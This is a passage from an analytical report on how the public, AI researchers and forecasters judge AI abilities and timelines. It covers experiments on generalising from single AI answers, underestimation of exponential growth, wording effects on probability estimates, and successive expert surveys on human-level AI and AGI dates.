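The more technical arguments, such as extending METR's trend, the speeding up of AI research, and limits on energy and chips, appear mainly among experts and forecasters. The METR chart has reached well beyond AI researchers, including to Wall Street investors, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. But polls of the general public mostly asked for dates or agreement, not reasons, so they can't show how many respondents had such arguments in mind.

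## Experiments on how people judge what AI can and will do

The reasons people give for an expectation may not be what produced it. Researchers can get closer to the cause with experiments, by changing what people see or how they answer and measuring the difference. Most such experiments on AI concern what it can do now rather than what it will do, and the classic work on how people judge rapid growth isn't about AI.

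### Present ability: generalising from one answer

Nobody can try a chatbot on everything, so people test it on a few questions and guess how it would do on others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured these guesses. Participants recruited online estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

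For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. When they did, wrong answers had more influence than right ones. The researchers trained a small language model to imitate the participants, and its predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

They then used this imitation to predict what people would expect of eight real AI models after seeing one answer, and compared those predictions with how the models did. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards confidence in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong. For users willing to rely on an answer they think is more likely right than wrong, expectations fitted GPT-4 best (0.569) and the much weaker Alpaca worst (0.466). For users who need to be 99% sure, the score counts wrong answers far more heavily, and the order reversed, with GPT-4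 last.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. But GPT-4 scored only slightly lower than Alpaca (0.379 versus 0.392), and the comparison used imitated beliefs rather than those of people who had used GPT-4. The individual failures are more persuasive. People who saw a correct answer to a puzzle about footballers swapping positions became more confident about an almost identical puzzle, yet Llama-2, one of the eight models, solved one and failed the other.

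### Present ability: assuming that what is hard for people is hard for AI

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested a rule that people might use to judge what AI can do. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and its success was almost unrelated to how hard people found them. It failed about a fifth of the easy problems and a similar share of the hard ones.

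The researchers then randomly assigned people to predict either ChatGPT's answers or those of a randomly chosen person, and paid them more for accurate predictions. The 911 people assigned to ChatGPT predicted an average success rate of 80%, which was almost exactly right, but they expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, predicted success fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 7 for a person. Human difficulty therefore affected predictions about ChatGPT roughly half as much as predictions about people, although participants should have ignored it when predicting ChatGPT's answers.

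In the next part, participants saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at either an easy or a hard problem, then revised a prediction. A success raised their expectations more if the problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. In the researchers' regressions, a success on a hard problem raised predictions by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. For failures, the difference was only about 5 points.

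A small calculation shows how this rule can mislead a user in both directions. Suppose an AI solves 80% of easy problems and 80% of hard ones. A user doesn't know this and thinks the AI, like a student, is equally likely to be strong or weak. The user expects a strong AI to solve 95% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, and a weak AI to solve 70% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones.

The user starts out 50% confident that the AI is strong. The user believes a strong AI would solve a hard problem 70% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time, so seeing the AI solve one raises that confidence to 87.5%. If the AI fails an easy problem, which the user expects from 30% of attempts by a weak AI and 5% by a strong one, confidence drops from 50% to about 14%. The user then applies the new opinion to every other problem.

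| What the user has seen | Expected success on easy problems | Expected success on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 82.5% | 40% |
| One success on a hard problem | 92% | 62.5% |
| One failure on an easy problem | 74% | 19% |
| *True rate* | *80%* | *80%* |

The user trusts the AI too much with easy work after the impressive success. After the silly mistake, the user expects it to solve fewer than one in five hard problems, when it would solve four in five. The user's arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the user wrongly assumes that AI has the same strengths and weaknesses as a student.

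More experience doesn't necessarily correct this. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people make 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and showed them the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy, giving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, would solve 72% overall, compared with 66% if the AI did everything.

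When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". With fewer than 60 people in each group, the margin of error on that 19-point difference is about 15 points, so the true effect could be quite small.

In another experiment, the researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, had misunderstood the question. One group saw mistakes a person might make, while the other saw stranger ones. If someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is more understandable than advice on baby food. Other parents had rated the two sets of answers as equally useless. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles,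 compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second went on to use Dewey, or roughly 15 and 6 people, so the evidence on actual use is weak.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. They also overestimated AI's performance relative to their own.

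All these experiments used AI models that are now old, and current models would solve most of the same problems. The experiments are still useful as evidence of how people judge AI, as long as AI is still better at some things than a person of the same overall ability.

### How far beliefs about the present affect dates

None of these experiments asked people when AI would match humans, so they can't show that seeing one success or one mistake changes a person's timeline. But someone who watches AI solve a famous mathematical problem may conclude that it is brilliant in general and has little left to learn, while someone who sees the same AI miscount the letters in a word may think it has decades to go.

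But the date people give also depends on how fast they think AI is improving, and the surveys suggest that this belief is largely separate from their opinion of today's AI. For instance, Anthropic's staff and US adults largely agreed about current AI but not about the following year. An experiment that changed only people's opinion of today's AI might therefore change their dates very little.

The experiments are a better guide to the order in which people expect AI to learn things. People who assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI will expect it to learn a skilled trade before it solves problems that defeat the best mathematicians. In 2023, AI researchers thought a machine that could wire a new house was about 17 years away. Three years later, an AI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Forecasts based on human difficulty could be much too late for mathematics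 and much too early for electrical work, even when the overall timeline looks reasonable.

### Growth over time: straight lines and doublings

People who extend a trend can make a different mistake, which is to underestimate exponential growth. In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a steeply rising series of yearly figures and asked them to predict its value for 1979. Ninety percent gave an answer less than half of what exponential growth implied.

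The answers followed a simple formula, which *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* restates. If a series grows as y = e^(bx), each step multiplies it by e^b. People continued it as though each step multiplied it by αe^(βb), with α at or slightly above 1 and β usually below 0.2. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.2, people would treat a series that doubles at every step as if it grew by about 15% per step (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). The paper also reports that showing people more of the series did not improve their extrapolations.

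Assuming linear growth can greatly change a timeline. Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a person 1 hour, then 2 hours, then 4 hours, at equal intervals. Someone who thinks in straight lines keeps adding the latest increase of 2 hours. This person expects AI to manage tasks of 4 + 5 × 2 = 14 hours after five more intervals, while continued doubling gives 4 × 2⁵ = 128 hours. Adding 2 hours at a time takes 62 intervals to reach 128 hours. If each interval lasts 129 days, METR's recent estimate of the doubling time, this person would expect AI to complete 128-hour tasks in about 22 years, while continued doubling would get there in 21 months.

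Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the classic study as an example of flawed research that other scientists kept citing. In any experiment of this kind, a few rising figures can't show that growth will continue at the same rate, so a person who gives a low answer may have missed the doubling, or may have seen it and expected it to stop.

Questions about the past avoid that difficulty because participants have no future slowdown to allow for. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. However,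 participants may simply have remembered the news badly.

The same researchers tested two remedies. A three-sentence reminder that cases were doubling every three days made people's guesses about the past more accurate, but didn't fully correct them. In another experiment, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. A randomly chosen half first estimated the number at four three-day intervals before then. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who estimated only the final number.

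The way a growth rate is worded also affects people's estimates. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, some people learned that an infection was growing by 26% a day and others that it was doubling every three days, which is almost the same rate. The correct answer was close to a million cases for both groups. The median guess was 15,000 for people given the daily rate and 256,000 for people given the doubling time, which was still only about a quarter of the true figure. Changing a chart's scale can also help. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 participants, people underestimated growth most when the chart had an ordinary scale. When it had a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same height, they came close to the right answer in some conditions.

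All this evidence is about how people extend a series of numbers, mostly about epidemics, so applying it to AI takes some care. METR already reports its trend as a doubling time, which is the more helpful wording. Working through that trend in steps would probably help people see what several more doublings imply, but it would not help them judge whether those doublings will happen, which is much of what forecasters disagree about. With the virus, for example, social distancing was meant to stop the doubling.

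Underestimating growth also can't explain most of the poll results, because it should make people expect AI later than the trend suggests. Americans polled in 2023 gave a median estimate of two years until AGI, much sooner than AI researchers expected. Few respondents can have reached their answer by extrapolating from a trend. The bias is more likely to matter for people who know the trend and reason from it, or for students who see a series of small improvements and assume that the next few years will bring more of the same.

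### Future dates: telling people when AI will arrive

If people's expectations came mainly from what they had heard, an expert forecast should change them. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults (summarized in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). They randomly assigned people to groups, three of which read that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive by a particular date, ranging from 2026 to 2060.

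ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that most people did not change their minds about when automation would affect them or what the government should do about it. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* adds that people who read the early date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a late one. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

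People reacted little overall, but they seem to have reacted more to the distant date. ScienceBlog describes people told 36 years as shrugging "a bit less" than people told two. If urgency were what mattered, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps readers didn't believe the early date. In March 2024, a claim that AI would threaten the jobs of nurses and software engineers by 2026 may have sounded like hype, while 2060 may have been easier to accept.

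The sample was large enough to rule out big effects but not small ones. If it was split into four equal groups, a difference of under 6 percentage points between two of them on a yes-or-no question could easily be due to chance.

The experiment measured when people thought automation would affect them. This is closer to a timeline than anything in the experiments on single answers, but it differs from when they think AI will match humans. A nurse could accept that human-level AI would exist by 2026 and still expect hospitals to take 20 years to use it. The experiment therefore shows that a short text about an early date does little to change what people expect for their own working lives, but it is weaker evidence that they rejected the date.

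Longer exposure to other people's forecasts doesn't always change people's estimates either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months exchanging estimates and arguments about threats to humanity, with rewards for sharing their best arguments. Neither group changed the other's estimates much. At the Harvard event on AI risk, by contrast, an hour raised most newcomers' estimates, though not those of self-described experts, so the difference may be due to how settled people's views were beforehand. Neither the tournament nor the event had a randomly chosen comparison group, and both concerned risk.

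Researchers have also shown different accounts of AI to more than 10,000 people and measured how worried they became. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that stories of future catastrophe raised concern, but present harms such as bias and disinformation worried people more. Worry is an even less direct measure than job expectations of when people expect AI to match humans, because a person can find a catastrophe more frightening after reading about it without expecting it any sooner.

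### Very small probabilities: percentages and "1 in X"

Changing the answer format had the largest effect in any of these studies. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a sample of college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample read ten examples of probabilities, such as a coin toss (1 in 2) and death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million.

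Bouchard (2025) points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

One explanation is that most people feel that extinction is very unlikely but have no number in mind. On a percentage scale, a few percent seems suitably low. After reading about lightning, people find 1 in 20 absurdly high and look for a number in the millions. The Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change had more influence. Testing a version with odds but no examples, or one with the same examples written as percentages, would separate the two effects.

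Estimates of such small chances are unstable even when the question stays the same. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two samples of more than 200 people each, recruited through the same website and asked the same question about extinction. One had a median of 1%, the other 0.00001%. A gap that large can appear if answers cluster around two values, a few percent and near zero. When slightly over half of the people are in the higher cluster, the median is also in that cluster, but it can drop by a factor of thousands if a few of them switch to near-zero answers.

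This makes it risky to compare groups. When both groups answered in percentages, the college graduates thought extinction by 2100 was five times as likely as superforecasters did (5% against 1%). If the graduates' answer in the other format were compared with the superforecasters' percentage, the graduates would appear to think extinction 150,000 times less likely. Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, so the format may affect them less, but the Institute tested only the public.

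For timelines, the problem arises mainly with extreme probabilities. A sceptic who thinks AI has almost no chance of matching humans by 2030 might write 2% in one format and 1 in 100,000 in another, so neither answer should be given much weight. Someone who thinks the chance by 2050 is about even can answer 50% or 1 in 2 equally easily. Surveys that ask for the year in which the chance reaches 10%, 50% or 90% also avoid tiny probabilities, because the researchers choose the probability and the respondent supplies only the year.

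Bouchard used the extinction result to argue that wording could also have distorted answers to LEAP's question about three scenarios for 2030. Even the slowest scenario assumes considerable progress, and offering it as the low end might lead panellists to expect more than they otherwise would. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied that the extinction result reflects the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities and should not be confused with wording effects in general. Murphy is right about the size of the effect, since an answer of 23% could not rise by a factor of 750,000.

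But ordinary probabilities can still shift a lot, as AI researchers' forecasts about surgeons did when the format changed. Murphy said that LEAP is running its own tests of wording and format. Such a test could settle Bouchard's complaint by giving a randomly chosen half of the panel a version in which AI barely improves in the slowest scenario.

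## What experts and trained forecasters predict

How a question is worded also affects experts' forecasts. Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, keeping most of the questions the same. It ran the fourth in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

The table shows when the researchers' averaged forecasts reached a 50% chance of each milestone. The dates for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the fourth from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents.

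| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved from 2016 to 2022, then became 13 years earlier between summer 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues tested this change among respondents who answered in the fixed-probabilities format and found it unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the added venues had similar opinions to the rest.

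Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel. Their 50% dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Researchers may also have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of any particular step towards HLMI.

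A steady average can also hide changes of mind. *Forecasting AI Progress*, published in 2022, surveyed 296 people in 2019 who had presented at two major AI conferences. Those contacted for the first time gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, close to the 2058 date that the paper gives for the 2016 survey. But people who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, increasing their expected wait from 46 years to 57.

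The December 2024 answers predate the progress of 2025 and 2026. A small poll suggests that many researchers now expect human-level AI soon. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

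That definition is much easier to meet than HLMI, and the sample is too small and informal to count as a fifth survey in the series. Some of the researchers also expected AGI soon without thinking that today's methods were enough. 66% thought AGI already existed or would within five years, and 52.4% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have said both.

### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 69 years

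In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation. Grace and colleagues gave different versions of their questions to random subsets of respondents, so the groups' beliefs should have differed only by chance.

They also used the same question format throughout for each person, either giving probabilities and asking for years or giving years and asking for probabilities. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts includes the median answers before any curve-fitting or averaging.

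| Question in 2023 | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (full automation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The median answer put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away in one question format and 40 years away in the other. This may be because asking for the number of years until a 90% chance implies that the chance will eventually get that high, while asking for the chance within ten years makes it easy to answer zero, as at least half of the people asked about occupations did.

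The choice between tasks and occupations mattered even more. The average dates for these two closely related milestones were 69 years apart, more than five times the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. That gap suggests researchers don't have one stable timeline, so 2047 shouldn't be treated as the date they would give if human-level AI were described another way.

Connacher Murphy of LEAP, replying to Bouchard, said one could reasonably deny that automating all tasks means automating all occupations. A job may involve more than the tasks someone would list for it, such as noticing what needs doing. But as thezvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey*, HLMI is already a very high bar because it covers every task, not just intellectual ones. Noticing what needs doing is presumably a task too, so it is hard to see why automating all occupations would take another 69 years.

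*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey question told respondents to ignore adoption. If specialists writing a review can miss that instruction, busy respondents probably can too.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it, then assumed the rest would come at the same rate. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This somewhat supports the earlier date, but reaching human level in one area is easier than in everything.

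### One combined estimate

Reports of these surveys usually give only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski found that the HLMI results had been reported far more widely than those for full automation. AI Impacts also gave only the HLMI date when it announced its preliminary 2022 result, though *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) acknowledged that leaving out the answers about occupations biased the headline figure.

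Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers to both questions and used the median probability for each year instead of the mean. One confident researcher can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. For example, if three researchers put the chance of automation by some year at 1%, 10% and 85%, the mean is 32% but the median is 10%.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
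|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski does not fully trust the choices behind the 2073 date. He has moderate confidence that combining the two questions is an improvement, but very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. (His recalculation also gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.) Since both dates were earlier in the 2024 survey, the same method would presumably now give a date before 2073.

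The range of opinion may be more informative than any of these dates. In the combined analysis, the middle half of researchers gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of automation by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. On full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, opinion split into two large clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. An average of 50% in such a group may describe almost nobody's view, and a larger sample would estimate that average more precisely without reducing the disagreement.

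### LEAP's forecast of AGI

LEAP's panellists answered much more recently, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Their definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and requires AI to outperform professionals at their 2025 level.

The experts' median answer was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Their median date, assuming it arrives by then, was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, on the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

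Multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8 removes the assumption that AGI comes before 2100:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the conditional chance rises evenly between those years, the overall chance reaches 45% around 2054 and 50% around 2057. Quoting 2050 as the experts' median date is therefore about seven years too early. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is likewise about 40%.

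Multiplying group medians is only approximate, because the person with the median probability may not be the person with the median date. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 90%, 80% and 40%, and their median dates, if it comes by then, are 2080, 2040 and 2050. The group medians are 80% and 2050, which suggests a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). But if the three put the chance of AGI by 2050, given that it comes before 2100, at 20%, 65% and 50%, their overall chances by 2050 are 18%, 52% and 20%, and the median is 20%. Measuring the error for LEAP would require each panellist's own answers.

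The question was also about when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it first does. Checking every non-physical occupation would take time, and some panellists might demand more evidence than others. Researchers in the Cybernews poll disagreed about whether AGI already existed, with over a fifth saying it did. Agreement could also come too early, if an impressive system persuaded most of the panel before it met the full definition.

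Even so, it's odd that LEAP's experts gave a later date for their AGI milestone (about 2057) than AI researchers gave in December 2024 for HLMI (about 2042), since HLMI is harder to reach. The need for agreement might explain a few years of the difference. Some of the rest may come from the answer format or the method of combining answers, both of which strongly affected results in the AI Impacts surveys.

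The median forecast among LEAP's experts was that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. The experts apparently expected a long delay between that milestone and AI outperforming professionals in every office job, so their late date does not seem to come from expecting current progress to stop soon.

Superforecasters probably expect AGI sooner than they did a few years ago. In 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, 33 of them gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition, which includes robotics. Definitions differ too much between surveys to measure the change, but LEAP has asked the same experts and superforecasters one question twice. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both groups raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

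### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP had earlier asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for 2030. But the Institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), originally reported the answers as probabilities, with the average expert giving rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

Bouchard objected that a predicted vote share doesn't reveal a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be far more than 55% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario would answer 30% whether barely confident or almost certain of that figure.

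Suppose panellists expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 5% otherwise. If they report the most likely share, they will answer 5% whether they think rapid progress has a 10% or a 45% chance. If they average over the two possibilities, they will answer 13% when they think the chance is 10%, and 41% when they think it is 45%. The second method gives answers close to the probabilities, but the published figures don't show which method people used.

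Murphy defended the format because it allows LEAP to reward accurate predictions on a question with no objective answer, and because similar methods have drawn on the wisdom of crowds before. Murphy also agreed that the report should make clear that panellists were choosing the best match. By 2 December 2025, the Institute had changed both the report and the announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. Bouchard credits titotal with persuading the Institute that the original wording was an error.

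The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. A panellist who is 80% sure of that can answer 80% without predicting the exact share.

### Metaculus and AI safety leaders

Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. As of February 2026, they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours.

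Their median date for AGI moved much earlier, then slightly later. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that it went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. 80,000 Hours notes that the 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later during the year before February 2026, which implies that the median was about 2031 in early 2025.

People who work on the risks of advanced AI give similar dates. In February 2026, the Summit on Existential Security surveyed leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The middle half of their dates for a 50% chance of AGI ran from about 2032 to 2037, and for a 25% chance, from about 2028 to 2032. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, by contrast, the middle half of the dates for a 50% chance of automating all tasks or occupations ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

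Safety leaders therefore agree with one another far more than AI researchers do, though the two groups answered different questions. Forecasters who agree on a median date can still be very uncertain about it. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published very wide forecasts for superintelligence. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it arrives by 2027 and a 90% chance that it arrives by 2195, while Lifland's corresponding dates were 2028 and 2165.

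### What heads of laboratories said in 2026

Most of the laboratory heads who gave dates in early 2026 expected AGI, or something close to it, very soon. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) collects several of their statements:

| Who | When | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | Davos, 2026 | AGI by the end of 2026, if xAI can build enough infrastructure |
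| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Davos, 2026 | AGI within a few years, possibly by 2027 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks in 12–18 months |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Early 2026 | About a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 |

Only Hassabis gave a probability. "Possibly by 2027" could mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance, so it can't be compared directly with a median date. The deadline for Suleyman's prediction falls between February and August 2027, but the prediction covers only "most professional tasks", which is well short of every task. Musk had earlier predicted AGI by 2025 and then by 2026. Not everyone who has worked at a leading laboratory expects AGI so soon. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it was still a decade away because current AI agents were not close to general ability.

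### Who is in each group

Much of the difference between groups' forecasts could come from who joins them. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away is unlikely to start a company to build it or spend a career preparing for it. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and 80,000 Hours thinks they are unusually interested in AI. This selection probably leads each group to predict earlier dates than equally informed people outside it would.

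The same problem affected earlier expert surveys. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040. Of the survey's 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the most cited authors in AI. The paper conjectures that experts who don't specialise in AGI would be more cautious. The 2040 date is close to the latest AI Impacts result, but that doesn't show the early respondents were representative.

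AI Impacts avoids much of this selection by inviting people based on what they have published, regardless of their views on AGI. But for the 2024 survey it emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, before removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled. If such staff expect faster progress, as Anthropic's do, the published dates may be somewhat later than the field as a whole expects.

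Researchers would disagree even in a representative sample. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. A survey's average can therefore depend partly on how many people from each region answer it.

Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation across all three. This effort should reduce careless answers, but careful thought about AGI may still not lead to an accurate date.

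Earlier research found that superforecasters' advantage in geopolitical forecasting persisted over several years. But Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts had.

None of these groups should be the standard for judging everyone else's timeline. The AI Impacts surveys are the best evidence of how researchers' views have changed, because they have kept the same definitions and formats for years. LEAP gives the better current forecast for non-physical work, since its definition is precise and its answers are from 2026. But its median of about 2057 is too uncertain to rule out 2040 or 2070, especially when Metaculus forecasters and safety leaders expect AGI in the 2030s.

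## How to compare lay expectations with expert forecasts

The report on the Harvard survey contains one of the few direct comparisons between students and experts. About half of the students who had taken an AI class agreed with the survey's 30-year statement, and AI researchers surveyed the year before had given a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Hirabayashi and colleagues wrote that the students' expectations "roughly line up" with the experts'.

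Students and experts might have similar expectations, but the two 50% figures don't show it, because one is the share of students who agreed with a statement and the other is a probability from expert forecasts. If half the students were certain that AI would overtake humans by 2054 and the rest were certain that it would not, half would agree with the statement. Half would also agree if everyone thought the chances were almost even, with half the students at 51% and the rest at 49%.

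### What an agreement rate implies about probability

Suppose students agreed if they thought the event more likely than not, and chose another answer if they didn't. Let s be the share who agreed. The average probability is lowest if everyone who agreed gave the event a probability just above 50% and everyone else gave it 0%, which gives s × 1/2 + (1 − s) × 0 = s/2. It is highest if everyone who agreed was certain and everyone else gave the event a probability just below 50%, which gives s × 1 + (1 − s) × 1/2 = 1/2 + s/2.

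An agreement rate of 50% therefore fits any average probability from 25% to 75%. The range is always 50 percentage points wide, and surveying more students would not narrow it. It is 20% to 70% for the whole Harvard sample, about 40% of whom agreed, and 17% to 67% for students without an AI class, about a third of whom agreed. Students with an AI class agreed more often, but their average probability could have been the same as that of other students, or lower.

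Students may also have used a different cut-off. If they agreed only when they thought the probability was at least t, the limits on the average become s × t and s + (1 − s) × t. With half agreeing and a cut-off of 70%, the average lies between 35% and 85%. If a fifth of the class had chosen "neutral" and all of them meant exactly 50%, the original range would shrink to 35–75%, but there is no way to know what they meant.

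The experts' figure is just as hard to turn into an agreement rate. With an average of 50% by 2047, the share of experts who think HLMI more likely than not by then could be zero, if all of them gave exactly 50%, or 98%, if 98 out of 100 gave 51% and the other two gave 1%. For the same reason, the roughly 45% chance of AGI by 2054 implied by LEAP's expert medians can't be compared with the 40% of Harvard students who agreed, even though the deadline is the same and the numbers are close.

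### A fairer comparison

Probabilities can be converted into agreement rates, but not the reverse. The 50% of students who agreed should therefore be compared with the share of experts who gave the same event at least a 50% chance of happening by 2054.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers allows a rough estimate of how many would have agreed that HLMI would arrive by 2054. Among researchers who answered in years, the median date for a 50% chance was 2043, 20 years away, so at least half would have agreed. Among those who answered in probabilities, the median was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40, so probably fewer than half would have agreed. In Adamczewski's analysis, which also included answers about occupations, a quarter of researchers gave at least a 60% chance by 2048, but the median didn't reach 50% until 2073. That puts the share who would have agreed between a quarter and a half.

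Hirabayashi and colleagues may therefore have been about right, or the students may have been somewhat more confident than the researchers. But the students' statement was probably easier to satisfy, because it was worded as "almost all regards" and had no cost condition, so more researchers might have agreed with it than with the same deadline for HLMI.

The same steps work for other comparisons:

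1. **Match the event.** Use the same definition for both groups, including whether it covers physical work and cost.
2. **Match the date.** The Harvard report later says that 40% of students expect AI to outperform humans "within their lifetimes", but the question gave them 30 years.
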